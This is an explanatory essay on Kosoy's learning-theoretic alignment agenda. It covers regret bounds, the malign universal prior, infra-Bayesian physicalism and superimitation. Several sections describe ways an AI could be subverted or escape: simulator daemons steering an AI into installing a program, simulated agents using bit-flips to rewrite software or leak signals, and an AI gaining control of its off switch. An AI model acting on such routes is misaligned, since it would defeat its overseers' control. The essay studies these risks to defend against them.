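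In her formal version, the AI has a prior over possible worlds, and at any time one chooses to measure the result,

average over worlds of max(0, user's result − AI's result) ≤ ε.

The maximum prevents gains in one world from cancelling losses in another. For example, if two worlds are equally likely, and the AI improves the result by 0.5 in one and worsens it by 0.1 in the other, it improves the result on average. But its score on this measure is 0.05, so it fails if ε is 0.01. The formula averages over the AI's prior, while the principle refers to the user's beliefs, so the prior and those beliefs must be reasonably close for the formula to match the principle.

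An AI can satisfy the principle trivially by always letting the user act. Kosoy's timeline-driven learning is meant to show that an AI can do better than that. The user works on a task and regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail within various periods if they continue alone. In the sample report in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, the user gives a 0.01% chance of success within the next hour, a 0.01% chance of failure and a 99.98% chance of still working on the task. The AI learns how the user acts and which actions tend to improve later reports.

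If the AI maximized the reported chance of success, it might make the user overconfident instead of helping. It therefore acts as a quantilizer over short periods, with the user's own behaviour as the base distribution. The scheme counts manipulation of the user or the reports as failure, so if a user working alone has a 0.01% chance of failing in the next hour, their chance of becoming corrupted in that hour is at most 0.01%. An AI that picks from the best 1% of what the user might do in that hour raises this chance at most a hundredfold, to 1%.

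Suppose the user starts with a 20% chance of eventual success, and the AI's choice raises the average report to 25%. At most one percentage point of that can come from corrupted reports, so the true chance is at least 24%. The AI can then repeat the process, as long as each expected improvement exceeds the added risk.

The reports have to cover short periods because the AI is most useful for tasks the user would probably fail. An 80% chance of eventual failure gives no useful limit on corruption, whereas a 0.01% chance of failure in the next hour does. The method differs from an ordinary series of quantilized choices, in which an AI can combine individually normal steps into a plan of its own. When a reader raised this problem, Kosoy answered that each short manoeuvre aims only at the user's assessment at the end of that manoeuvre, not at a long-term goal chosen by the AI.

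The scheme depends on strong assumptions about the user. If the real risk of failure in an hour is 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the limit on corruption rises to 10%, and the guaranteed chance of success falls to 15%, which is lower than the chance without help. By the 3/n rule, confirming a risk of 0.01% per hour would take 30,000 hours without a failure, or about 15 years of full-time work. The user must also sometimes do useful things for the AI to select, and the AI needs an accurate model of the user's behaviour.

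The same reader noted that chess computers win partly by making moves that people consider bad. Kosoy accepted that an AI limited to positions the user likes would play worse than an unrestricted one, but she expected it to play much better than the user, which might be enough. She considers the method's assumptions weaker than those of her earlier delegation schemes. She presented the method mainly as evidence that the principle is achievable, and later wrote that her first account of it was not entirely right.

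The principle also makes the idea of corrigibility, or not resisting correction, more precise. People usually want corrigibility in case the AI's design is flawed, but a flaw could also destroy the corrigibility, so Kosoy argues that one must say which parts of the design are reliable. Her principle relies on what the AI knows about the user's behaviour and preferences. This knowledge may be incomplete, but the AI will not resist a change unless it is very confident that resisting would do no harm.

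### Goals about things the agent never sees

Many human goals concern things that no one observes directly, such as how many people have malaria. A designer could replace the actual number of cases with the number expected given the agent's observations. The agent would then have an ordinary reward, but a guarantee about that reward may not apply to the real goal.

Suppose an agent sends either drug A or drug B to a distant region each day and never learns the result. It assigns 90% probability to only A working and 10% to only B working. Its expected reward is 0.9 for sending A and 0.1 for sending B, so it always sends A and has zero regret measured by expected reward. If only B works, its regret measured by the real goal is as high as possible. The two possible worlds look the same to the agent, so no amount of experience corrects this, even though it can switch drugs on any day and no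 trap is involved.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives two further reasons against using the expected value. Proofs often need assumptions about the goal, such as simplicity, that may be natural for the real goal but not for its translation into observations. Also, two agents with different sensors would have goals about different things, so we couldn't say whether their goals agree.

For problems without lasting states, the theory of partial monitoring describes how regret grows when outcomes are hidden. If the agent can learn what it needs from the actions it would take anyway, regret over T rounds can grow like √T. If it has to sacrifice reward to gain information, regret grows like T^(2/3). In the malaria example, paying for surveys might be such a sacrifice. Over a million rounds, these rates give about 1,000 and 10,000 units of regret, ignoring constants. If no action reveals the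 relevant facts, regret grows in proportion to T. Kosoy wants to extend this theory to environments with states.

Kosoy's proposed framework states the goal in terms of an ontology, which is a partial description of the hidden world. An ontology might say that there are villages, that each has some number of malaria cases, and that the agent sees only clinic reports. The agent then learns a more detailed model that fits this description. A good ontology shouldn't restrict what the agent can discover. For example, it shouldn't allow only ten villages, because the agent might find an eleventh. Kosoy first found it hard to combine this openness with a meaningful hidden reward, but later found many examples that have both, including some with finitely many states.

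Instrumental reward functions, which depend on how the future would respond to the agent's actions, already have a learning guarantee. But researchers have no simple way to use them to write down a goal such as reducing malaria. Linking the two approaches could give researchers goals that are easy to state and possible to learn.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

To learn a person's goal from their behaviour, an AI has to know how the two are connected. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone doesn't determine this connection. Someone who often loses at chess might want to win but play badly, or want to lose and be good at losing. They might also have no goal beyond making exactly the moves they make. All these accounts can predict the same moves, so an AI that chose the wrong one could predict the person perfectly and still help them lose when they wanted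 to win. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that choosing the simplest account doesn't reliably pick out the right one.

Kosoy's answer is to measure how much a goal explains beyond the cost of stating it. Her measure of agency considers every computable goal U and every version M of the Solomonoff prior. For a policy π, the score is the highest value of

(length of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π at U) − (length of the description of U and M).

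Both lengths are in bits. Suppose "win at chess" and the prior take 1,000 bits to describe, and the simplest policy that wins as often as our player takes 5,000. The goal of winning then scores 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000. Suppose also that the player's exact policy takes 20,000 bits. The goal of making exactly those moves has to contain the whole policy, so it also takes about 20,000 bits and scores about zero. The goal of losing scores below zero, because a very short program that resigns at once is at least as good at losing as a player who tries to win. Both contrived goals therefore score far lower than winning, and this result doesn't require the player to be perfectly rational.

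However, the measure can underrate real agents, as one of Kosoy's readers pointed out. A short program can play chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. The simplest policy that matches our player might therefore take 1,500 bits instead of 5,000, and the score would fall from 4,000 to 500. Kosoy agreed that the version without limits on computation is only a toy model. A realistic version would also penalize running time, and exhaustive search takes a lot of it. She would prefer to base that version on the frugal prior, which nobody has found yet.

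It is also unclear how precisely the best-scoring goal matches the real one. Kosoy's first conjecture was that two goals with the same optimal policy must be essentially the same. This was false as stated, because the goals can differ in futures the policy never enters. In Go, for example, scoring one bizarre losing position slightly lower changes the goal but not the winning strategy.

For a policy that stays the same, such differences don't matter. But an AI that pursues the inferred goal with greater abilities may enter exactly those futures. A person who has never been able to alter the climate has shown little about which climate they would choose. A repaired theorem would need to limit the possible goals in situations that the AI can reach but the person can't. (Kosoy's superimitation scheme, in which an AI pursues someone's goals better than they can, builds on this agency measure.)

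### Do people have utility functions?

Even an ideal method of inferring people's utility functions would fail if people didn't have them. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which people systematically violate the conditions for expected utility, and conclude that any approach based purely on maximization is bound to fail. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that some values may be impossible to compare, and that rational agents need not maximize expected utility. It proposes aligning AI with norms suited to its social role instead of with anyone's preferences.

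Kosoy doubts that much of the research on human irrationality would replicate, but her main argument doesn't depend on this. When people learn that a choice was irrational, they generally recognize it as a mistake and try to choose differently. She takes this as evidence that such lapses are not part of what they value. Her account of imperfect rationality also allows for events that corrupt a person's values, provided this rarely happens when the person is left alone. Whether that condition holds depends on the person's surroundings, so on her account a person's brain alone doesn't fully determine their values.

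She also argues that anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned assumes that people have reasonably well-defined values, since otherwise the AI would have nothing to be aligned with. She would extend the theory if a person turns out to be several competing agents, or to want different things at different times, though she thinks such parts might cooperate well enough to count as one agent.

This is a better answer to the evidence about mistakes than to the argument about values that can't be compared. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in law and one in music. If they valued the two exactly equally, an extra $1,000 a year in law would lead them to choose law. But many people would still be undecided, and after thinking it over, they wouldn't call their indecision a mistake. An AI could represent such a person by a set of utility functions, but there may be no policy with low regret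 for all of them.

The proposal to use social norms fits the theory more easily. A regret bound doesn't require the reward to come from anyone's preferences, so a designer could reward a medical AI for acting as a good doctor should. The AI would still have to learn what that means in cases nobody has described, and a learned model of good conduct can have the same rare, exploitable errors as any other reward model.

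## Ruling out hostile hypotheses: physicalism and superimitation

An AI with the right goal can still do great harm if it holds the wrong beliefs. Experience corrects most false beliefs, but some hypotheses contain agents with their own aims, and these agents may choose their predictions to influence what the AI does. Kosoy calls them daemons.

A broad prior almost inevitably includes hostile hypotheses. The Solomonoff prior covers every program, including programs that simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants. Neural networks might also acquire hostile hypotheses, because training selects for models that work well, and a model with a capable planner inside it may work well. Safety researchers call such a planner a mesa-optimizer. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes both cases as the same failure, in which the AI adopts a hypothesis that its user would not have endorsed.

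### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, gives a lot of weight to hostile hypotheses. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where this would matter. People ask a predictor what someone will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. They get the answer a year early and act on it.

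Some very short programs produce rich worlds. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. In a large world of this kind, a civilization might evolve, survive for a very long time and discover that its laws are simple. Its members could then work out that whatever they write in some conspicuous place counts as the output of a short program, and so has noticeable weight in the universal prior. They could also realize that people in other worlds base decisions on this prior. If they care about those worlds, they can simulate the predictor's surroundings, reproduce exactly the data it has seen, and change what comes next at a moment that matters. The core argument of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* is that many programs contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the prior and will succeed.

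Nothing passes between the worlds. The simulators have influence only because the predictor takes their world seriously as an explanation of its data.

Whether the simulators have enough influence depends on how many bits their hypothesis takes to describe, compared with the true one. Suppose the true hypothesis about a camera's data takes 400 bits for the laws of physics and 300 more to pick out the camera and turn particles into pixels. Suppose the simulators' world also takes 400 bits, but specifying where they write their output takes only 290, because they chose a place that is easy to describe. Their hypothesis is ten bits shorter, so it gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the true one. Both hypotheses predict the same observations until the simulators choose to diverge, so the data can't reduce this advantage before then.

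Hostile hypotheses are a minor problem for ordinary prediction. A hostile hypothesis loses most of its weight once it makes a confident wrong prediction, and a Solomonoff predictor makes only a limited number of such errors. But a single error can cause lasting harm if it leads the AI to do something irreversible.

Nobody knows how to do the actual count. The simulators have to divide their output among their targets, so if they imitate a million AIs, each imitation needs about 20 extra bits, which would more than cancel the advantage in the example. But they can concentrate on the few AIs whose predictions matter most, whereas the ordinary explanation has to single out one camera among countless physical objects. One critic accepts that hostile hypotheses exist but denies that they make up most of the prior. The simulators must also predict the prior to influence it, but it includes their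 own simulations and those of their rivals, so they have to work with an approximation that contains still coarser approximations. It is unclear whether this series converges on anything useful. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* moves from doubting the argument to giving it some credence, because of an apparent mistake in the universal distribution, but still has many reservations.

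The argument is weak as a forecast, because no working AI uses the universal prior and none has enough compute to run a hypothesis that simulates a civilization. It is more useful as a test of proposed guarantees, since a proof that covers a very broad class of hypotheses has to cover the hostile ones too.

### Asking the advisor when the hypotheses disagree

Kosoy's 2018 answer relies on delegation, in which the AI acts alone only if every hypothesis it has not ruled out assigns some probability to the human advisor taking the same action.

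Suppose an AI runs an electricity grid and wants to keep the lights on. A superintelligence called Mu, in some other world, simulates the grid. In the simulation, the only way to prevent a permanent blackout is to install a certain program before noon. In the real world there is no such danger, and the program would serve Mu. If the AI gives 1,024 times as much weight to being in the simulation as to being in the real world, it is 99.9% sure that it should install the program. It would then hand the grid over to Mu even though its goal is correct.

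A human engineer would never install an unknown program on a real grid, so the true hypothesis gives this action zero probability. A delegating AI therefore leaves the decision to the engineer, who refuses. If a sane engineer in Mu's world would install the program at least one time in ten, each refusal cuts the odds in favour of the simulation by at least a tenth, and 66 refusals bring them to even. The AI only has to keep asking, even if it hasn't changed its mind by noon, and it will do so for as long as it retains the true hypothesis.

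The defence can fail when that condition is not met. At odds of 1,024 to 1 against it, the true hypothesis has a probability of about 0.001. A learner that drops every hypothesis below 0.01 discards it at the start, before the engineer has provided any evidence. Only Mu's hypothesis remains, so there is no disagreement to prompt the learner to ask.

A threshold of 0.0005 would keep the true hypothesis. But the limit on the number of questions grows in inverse proportion to the threshold, so the AI might have to ask 20 times as many questions. If Mu's hypothesis were 100 bits shorter than the true one, the threshold would have to be below 10⁻³⁰, and the limit would grow by a factor of more than 10²⁸. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* mentions a gap of 500 bits, which corresponds to a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰, and a learner could then keep the true hypothesis only by seriously considering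 almost every other hypothesis too.

Taking almost every theory seriously is also dangerous. In the filter that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024, any sufficiently plausible theory can block an action by predicting harm. A hostile theory could selectively block actions its simulators want to prevent, such as upgrading the AI's safeguards, by predicting that those actions would be disastrous.

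Kosoy suggested narrowing the gap by changing how the prior measures description length. If the AI's own source code adds only one unit to that length, the short description "the place where this code runs" is enough to locate the AI. The true hypothesis then no longer needs hundreds of bits to specify one computer on Earth.

A reader of a later discussion asked why the AI shouldn't act as though it were never in a simulation, which would leave the simulators with nothing to gain. This would work if the AI could identify the simulation hypotheses. In a prior over programs, that would require a mathematical test for whether a program contains agents who are simulating the AI.

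### Computations that escape through side effects

So far the daemon has misled the AI about what to do, acting only through the AI's normal outputs. Kosoy calls this a Cartesian attack because it leaves the boundary between the AI and the world intact. In a non-Cartesian attack, the daemon exploits the fact that computation is a physical process. For example, repeatedly reading one row of some memory chips can flip bits in the next row. An agent simulated inside the AI might use such a flaw to rewrite the AI's software or send a signal out of the building.

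A regret bound gives no protection here, because it assumes that the computer runs the algorithm as written. An AI that runs programs to learn from their results is especially vulnerable if it is certain that running a program never has side effects. It could simulate a malign agent and let that agent escape.

Kosoy's most thorough defence is to run the whole AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. The daemon can still compute, but it doesn't have the key, so it can't choose the physical patterns that its computation produces in the chips. This requires that the encryption withstand quantum computers and that the daemon have no access to physical processes more powerful than a quantum computer. The key should come from quantum randomness, and its owners should keep it far from the AI's hardware.

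However, an encrypted AI might run so slowly that unprotected rivals would overtake it. Kosoy thought developers could accept the slowdown if hardware were already far more powerful than a superintelligence needs, or if a national or international project had a huge lead in computing power.

The alternative is formal verification. Engineers would build a physical model of the software, the hardware and the immediate surroundings, then prove that the software can't be broken from within and that very little information can leak out except through the proper outputs. Some leakage is probably unavoidable, so the proof would also have to show that an aligned AI defeats a daemon that can use only this narrow channel. In 2018 Kosoy didn't know what form that last argument would take. A simple physical model is easier to verify, but a complex one may allow for hardware that is easier to protect.

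For AIs that run many programs, she later suggested slightly randomizing the code each time. An exploit that depends on a precise sequence of instructions would then usually fail.

### Hypotheses without a privileged observer

Encryption does not protect against Mu, whose hypothesis has an advantage because of how the AI describes the world. AIXI and similar agents treat their own actions and observations as fundamental, so every hypothesis must include "bridge rules" that connect the physics to the agent's sensors. Mu can make its bridge rules short.

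Bridge rules cause other problems. Suppose an agent considers the hypothesis that physics works as usual unless every pixel of its camera turns the same colour, in which case a constant of nature doubles. In terms of pixels, this exception might take 20 bits to describe, so the agent gives it a relative weight of about one in a million. A description in terms of particles would also have to describe the camera. If that took another 300 bits, the weight would fall by a further factor of 10⁹⁰. Kosoy and Appel remark that throwing a towel over a camera shouldn't break physics. An agent that takes its own existence for granted also can't count its existence as evidence for evolution, so it can't use that evidence to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics.

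Kosoy and Appel's remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism. A physicalist hypothesis uses sets of probability distributions to describe the universe and the results of computations together, and it gives the agent no special place. The agent finds itself by working out where the universe runs its source code.

For this, the theory needs a definition of what it means for a universe to run a computation. Take two programs that each output 0 or 1, so the conceivable combinations of results are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose that in some physical history, someone runs the first program, sees a 1 and writes it down. This history is compatible with only 10 and 11. The first program's result is 1 in both, so the history runs that program. The second program's result could be either 0 or 1, so nothing in the history depends on it, and the history doesn't run that program. Marcus Ogren (2025) gives a similar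 example in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. If nothing in a universe would differ if 7 × 9 were 42, then nobody in that universe has multiplied 7 by 9, whether on paper, in their head or by laying out tiles.

The bridge transform derives such facts from a hypothesis. It lets the results of computations vary freely as long as the physical world's record of them stays the same. Ordinary probabilities don't work here. Kosoy points out that under a Bayesian hypothesis the transform implies that nearly every program is always running, because the hypothesis leaves no result open.

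The agent's goal then depends on which computations the universe runs. An agent that cares about people cares whether the computations that make up their lives run, even if nobody observes them. All physicalist agents have goals about which computations run, so it is easy to say when two of them have the same goal.

The agent also has to decide which of its possible actions it is responsible for. Kosoy and Appel count an action only if the universe really ran the agent's code at every earlier stage of the remembered history. Without this rule, the agent would have to plan for copies of itself with fake memories, so it couldn't trust its memories enough to learn from them.

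In the earlier example, removing the bridge rules (300 bits for our world and 290 for Mu's) leaves two worlds with laws of 400 bits each, so Mu's ten-bit advantage disappears. If Mu's laws were ten bits shorter than ours, though, Mu's world would still have 1,024 times the weight of ours. Physicalism removes the advantage of being easy to locate, but simulation hypotheses can remain likely for other reasons.

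### The monotonicity problem and its repair

The original theory had a disturbing consequence called the monotonicity principle. A physicalist agent could assign a positive value to a computation being run, but never a negative one, even if the computation was a person in agony.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* explains why with an example. An agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. Suppose the torture is worth −100 and the ice cream +1. The theory assumes that running exactly the same experience twice is no worse than running it once. It also leaves open whether any given computation is already running in some unobserved part of the universe, such as the inside of a quark.

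| Choice | If the same torture already runs elsewhere | If it runs nowhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the bargain | −99 | −99 |
| Refuse | −100 | 0 |

The agent judges each choice by its worst case, which is −99 for accepting and −100 for refusing, so it accepts. The ice cream doesn't have the same problem, because in the worst case no copy of it exists.

The essay argues that the flaw goes beyond physicalism. It arises for any infra-Bayesian agent that knows nothing about the unobserved universe and for which extra copies of a torment add less and less harm, a moral view the essay's author shares. Kosoy replied that it arises only if the hypotheses allow anything to be running anywhere. Physicalism allowed this because it gave hypotheses convenient properties when the agent refined its picture of the world, and she suspected these properties would matter for learning. She sometimes considered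 accepting the principle because an AI would create little suffering anyway, since it could use the same resources to produce something it values. The essay's author strongly rejected this defence, and it is a poor one for a safety theory because it makes the absence of torture depend on the AI preferring to use the resources for something else.

In 2025 Ogren published a repair, with mathematics by Kosoy. The old bridge transform always allowed for the possibility that every program is running. The new one starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs only the programs that the physics requires, and adds others only as needed for consistency. A hypothesis can now imply that a certain program isn't running. If the agent's hypothesis rules out the torture elsewhere, only the last column of the table remains, and the agent refuses.

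The repair introduces a problem, because a more specific hypothesis can now allow possibilities that a broader one rules out. Suppose a single program outputs 1 or 2, and the universe has only one possible physical state. If an agent knows nothing about the program or its connection to physics, the new transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent narrows its hypothesis to "the output is 1", the transform implies that the program is running. Total ignorance shouldn't produce a confident answer, and the old transform didn't have this defect. Nobody has shown whether the defect harms learning.

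The repaired agent can also object to what happens in its own thoughts. If a detailed simulation would amount to a suffering person, the agent can use rough estimates instead. Ogren notes that too much caution could stop the agent from learning, and suggests making it indifferent to simulations run on a single trusted computer.

### Superimitation, step by step

Physicalist superimitation uses this theory to give an AI its goal. An ordinary imitator tries to behave like a person. A superimitator works out what the person is trying to achieve and pursues it more effectively. In its simplest form, the scheme does the following for each hypothesis about the universe:

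1. Find all the agents. The bridge transform gives the computations that the universe runs, and Kosoy's agency measure picks out those that pursue goals.
2. Identify the user among them. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
3. Infer the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. Within each hypothesis, it measures utility by the goal of the user it found there.

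Identifying agents as computations avoids the question of where a person ends. A designer who specified a user by hand would have to choose between the user's muscle movements, the signals at the edge of their brain and perhaps their inner monologue. If the designer attached sensors to the muscles, the AI might learn to serve the sensors. A program also determines what the person would do in situations that never arise, which no recording of their behaviour can show.

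Kosoy proposes starting the AI in a room with one person so that it can identify that person as its user. The person reads everything the AI writes on a terminal, and the AI watches the person through a camera. Each quickly affects the other, and early on no other agent is in such a tight causal loop with the AI. The room has to be free of other agents, and the threshold for counting something as an agent has to be set correctly, or the AI might identify a fly as its user.

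The same causal analysis identifies when the AI begins to influence the user. The AI takes its goal from the user as they were before then, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

It is hard to guarantee that the AI will pursue the user's goal "more effectively" than the user does. Presumably, the AI can infer a goal perfectly only from an agent that pursues it perfectly, and nobody can improve on such an agent. If the user is less capable, the AI's mistakes about the goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it better. The AI therefore needs a definite advantage over the user. More sensors and more ways to act would help, but Kosoy finds this disappointing, because a superhuman AI should also think better. She prefers to model the advantage as faster hardware that can run computations the user can't.

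Adding up utilities across hypotheses is also crude, because it ignores deals that the possible users might want to make. A fuller version infers each possible user's beliefs as well and lets these users bargain, with the simple policy as the fallback if they fail to agree. Nash bargaining, the standard rule, chooses the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the fallback.

This defines what the AI should optimize, but not how to compute it. Kosoy hopes a practical algorithm could approximate the result without listing every hypothesis, as some learning algorithms already do for small problems.

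### A formal criterion of alignment

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes that an AI is aligned if it approximately maximizes

E[U],

where U is the user's utility function and the expectation E uses the user's own beliefs. It may seem odd to want an AI with one's own beliefs instead of better ones. But the AI can start from the same beliefs and gather more evidence. A user who is unsure whether a bridge is safe would want the AI to inspect it, and would expect a better result from an AI that does. From the user's point of view when deciding which AI to run, no other standard makes sense.

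The criterion can fail because of the AI's goal or because of its beliefs, and Mu's attack works through the beliefs. Suppose an action gains one unit of utility if the AI is in Mu's simulation and loses one if it is not. An AI that is 99.9% sure it is in the simulation expects to gain 0.998, while a user who gives the simulation a probability of 0.1% expects to lose 0.998. The AI therefore takes an action that the user considers a disaster, even though they have the same utility function.

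The criterion doesn't require the AI to accept correction. Kosoy considers corrigibility an unnatural concept that would be hard to formalize, though she thinks weak versions such as the Hippocratic principle may be feasible.

### Would the AI and the user agree?

Kosoy relies on an informal conjecture to show that the AI's beliefs match the user's. The conjecture is that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly shared evidence, should end up behaving as though they had similar beliefs.

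For agents like AIXI this is false. Suppose Alice is far more influential than Bob. Simulators have more reason to imitate Alice's surroundings, so Alice should take simulation hypotheses more seriously than Bob does. Even if both become convinced they are in simulations, each will believe the simulators are interested in his or her own point of view. The beliefs of an AI and its user could diverge in the same way, since the AI may soon be the more influential of the two.

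Physicalist agents have less room to disagree about whether they are in a simulation. If Alice watches Bob closely, anyone who simulates her surroundings has to simulate Bob too. Bob counts every place where the universe runs his program as somewhere he might be, including the simulation made for Alice. Alice and Bob therefore assign similar probabilities to being in that simulation. The AI may still conclude that it is probably in a simulation, but the user would conclude the same given the same evidence.

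Simulators might try to use a crude copy of the user, which the real user wouldn't recognize as themselves. The AI would have to be unable to tell the copy from the real user, and it is unclear whether a crude copy would be good enough. Kosoy suggests that, if necessary, the agent detector could also accept crude copies.

The condition about similar priors may cause more trouble. If the AI's prior differs from the user's by ten bits on some hypothesis, the probabilities they assign to it start out a factor of 1,024 apart. Shared evidence corrects this in time if every mistake is reversible, but in a world with traps, the AI might do something fatal first. Kosoy thinks the difference may not be critical, but she concedes that the scheme may have to use the user's inferred prior more directly.

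The conjecture also applies only if the user is a physicalist agent, and it is not clear that people are. We may value our own experiences in a way that no neutral description of the universe captures. Kosoy's alternative is a "transcartesian" AI, whose hypotheses would privilege the user instead of the AI itself. In 2023 she had only begun to sketch this. She also considered translating an observer-centred human goal into physicalist terms, but under the old theory the translation would have dropped everything the user wanted to prevent. The 2025 repair makes this translation more attractive.

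### Where the scheme stands

Kosoy argues that superimitation is the only proposal she knows of that credibly explains how to keep an AI free of hostile hypotheses without greatly limiting what it can do. The AI pursues goals in the world directly, and its plans needn't be ones people would predict or understand. She concedes that shaping the prior to deal with traps and side effects may still reduce the AI's performance.

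Because of this freedom, the essay on monotonicity opposes building a sovereign AI that maximizes a utility function based on debatable philosophical assumptions. Kosoy answered that she isn't calling for anyone to build one now. She hopes that research will either justify enough confidence in the assumptions or teach us a lot by failing to. The disagreement matters because if the agency measure identifies the wrong goal, the AI will pursue that goal with all its ability, and nothing in the criterion requires it to stop when people object.

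Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, sees the scheme mainly as evidence that basic questions about agency can lead to new safety ideas. He expects better ideas to follow, and thinks other researchers could borrow parts of the scheme. For example, a way to detect agents inside a hypothesis would be useful in many designs.

In her later review of the 2023 text, Kosoy called monotonicity by far the biggest problem with physicalism, and so with superimitation. (She has since renamed them formal computational realism and computational superimitation.) Now that a repair is available, Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Researchers have not yet defined regret for a physicalist agent in a way that makes learning possible, or proved a bound on it. Without such a bound, researchers can't say how much evidence the AI would need before it could identify its user or infer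 the user's goal, or how much harm it might do in the meantime.

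## Judging whether a proof applies to a real system

Superimitation has no regret bound that a developer could apply. Delegation, cautious imitation and the Bayesian filter each have a theorem, and a company might one day cite one of them as evidence that its product is safe. Anyone judging such a claim needs answers to six questions:

1. What quantity does the theorem bound? If it limits expected regret to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent may lose 1% of its reward in every run, or lose everything in one run in a hundred.
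2. Which environments does it cover, and does it hold in each of them or only on average over a prior?
3. What does it assume about people? They may have to answer at once, never make a fatal mistake, or report their own chances of success accurately.
4. At what horizon does the bound become informative? A proof that regret tends to zero gives no number until someone supplies the constants.
5. Can a computer run the algorithm on a problem of realistic size?
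6. Is the system that engineers built the algorithm in the proof? A faster approximation may be harmless, but the theorem no longer covers it.

### The delegation theorem and a language-model agent

Kosoy's delegation theorem is a good test case because it is one of the few that allow for traps. The table compares its assumptions with the properties of a current agent that runs on a language model, uses a browser and a command line, and asks a person to approve some of its actions.

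| Question | Delegation theorem | Language-model agent | What relaxes the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Regret, for a reward the designer has written down | Fails: developers train it on a learned reward | Regret bounds for learned rewards, if the data cover everything the agent might do |
| Environments | One of N listed MDPs, whose state the agent sees | Fails: nobody can list the possible states of the internet, and the agent sees little of it | Plaut and colleagues drop the list; infra-Bayesian bounds need only a true partial description, but exclude lasting traps |
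| People | The advisor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one | Fails: people approve requests unread, and the agent's own text influences them | Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a fallible mentor; Kosoy's timeline-driven learning allows for rare corruption of the user |
| Horizon | 5.5 × 10¹¹ steps for ten hypotheses, with an unknown constant | Fails: a task takes perhaps thousands of steps | Averaging regret over the prior cuts this to about 5.5 × 10⁷ |
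| Computation | The agent checks every remaining hypothesis at each step | Fails for any class rich enough to describe its work | Plaut and colleagues compare new situations with stored examples instead |
| Same algorithm | Posterior sampling with a rule for delegating | Fails: it is a trained network with no stated hypotheses | No theorem yet |

The designer also has to choose a horizon in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it. An agent tuned for a million steps has no guarantee over a billion steps.

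The repairs in the last column come from separate theorems and can't simply be combined. The theorem from Plaut and colleagues, for instance, requires a way to measure the distance between two situations, and nobody has one for shell commands. Because of these gaps, the delegation bound gives no number for this agent. That doesn't show the agent is dangerous, but its developers need other evidence.

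The bound that Lamb and colleagues give for their certified safety judges does much better on the last question, because it covers the actual fine-tuned network. But it limits only the error rate on examples from a fixed source, and a low error rate can still allow great harm. So far, theorems about real networks have bounded quantities like this error rate. Theorems that bound an agent's long-run losses assume an agent that nobody has built.

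### Can the theory cover neural networks?

The mismatch in the last row is the hardest to repair. Developers train today's agents by adjusting billions of weights until the outputs score well, without writing down a prior. A rule such as "delegate unless every remaining hypothesis permits the action" therefore can't be applied, because there is no explicit set of hypotheses to check.

Steven Byrnes doubts that an AI can reach human level just by reweighting a list of hypotheses, and he thinks the danger lies in what such a list leaves out. Suppose an AI has to predict whether an idea that someone is about to write down will turn out well. To predict this better than the writer, it must already have had the idea and worked through the consequences. Byrnes compares this to playing a video game, because the AI has to choose which thoughts to pursue and learn which choices worked well. A system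 that plans in order to understand a subject better may work out that it will understand more if nobody can switch it off. Byrnes argues that human brains learn in this way and that neural networks might come to do so during training. If so, a proof that begins with a good prior would leave out the dangerous process that produced the prior.

Kosoy replies that the network needn't contain a list, because any reasonable learning algorithm has vanishing Bayesian regret under some natural prior. Nobody has yet described that prior for deep learning, but she cites an early result by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that three-layer networks can learn anything a similar network with smooth enough components can express.

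In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy gave a reason to expect the prior to have a simple description. She argued that training a network is intractable in general, yet networks learn well from text, sound and images, so the world must have some general property that makes it learnable. She guesses that the world consists of parts that one can largely treat separately, and of processes that run on different scales of space and time. Her laboratory is working on a theory of how learners exploit such structure, which she hopes will either explain deep learning or lead to competitive algorithms with guarantees.

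The prior has to be "natural" because Leike and Hutter's dogmatic construction makes almost any computable policy, including doing nothing, optimal under some universal prior, so the existence of a prior proves very little. The prior must also exclude most traps, because no learner can have vanishing regret without help when its first mistake may be fatal. An AI that takes control of its own off switch may be making such a mistake. So even if Kosoy is right about deep reinforcement learning, her claim answers Byrnes only where people can undo the damage.

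Some evidence would help decide between Kosoy and Byrnes. If Kosoy is right, someone should be able to write down a prior and use it to predict accurately how fast a network's regret falls on new tasks across text, images and control. If networks never improved at some task that is simple under that prior, however long they trained, that would count against her. If Byrnes is right, learners without a process for choosing their own thoughts will stall at inventing concepts, and a regret proof for a system with such a process will need an explicit assumption about what the process aims at. Such a proof that didn't need the assumption would be strong evidence for Kosoy.

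### Singular learning theory

One attempt to find the missing prior starts from the networks themselves. With enough data, you can determine every parameter of a classical statistical model, but in a neural network many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. For example, if a neuron never activates, its outgoing weights can take any value. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models of this kind through the geometry of their loss.

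The central quantity in singular learning theory is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. If the data determine all d parameters, λ is d/2, while a direction that never affects the loss adds nothing to λ. For example, if a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss is (u + v)², only their sum affects the loss, so λ is 1/2 rather than 1. Cutting ε by a factor of 100 then cuts the volume by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

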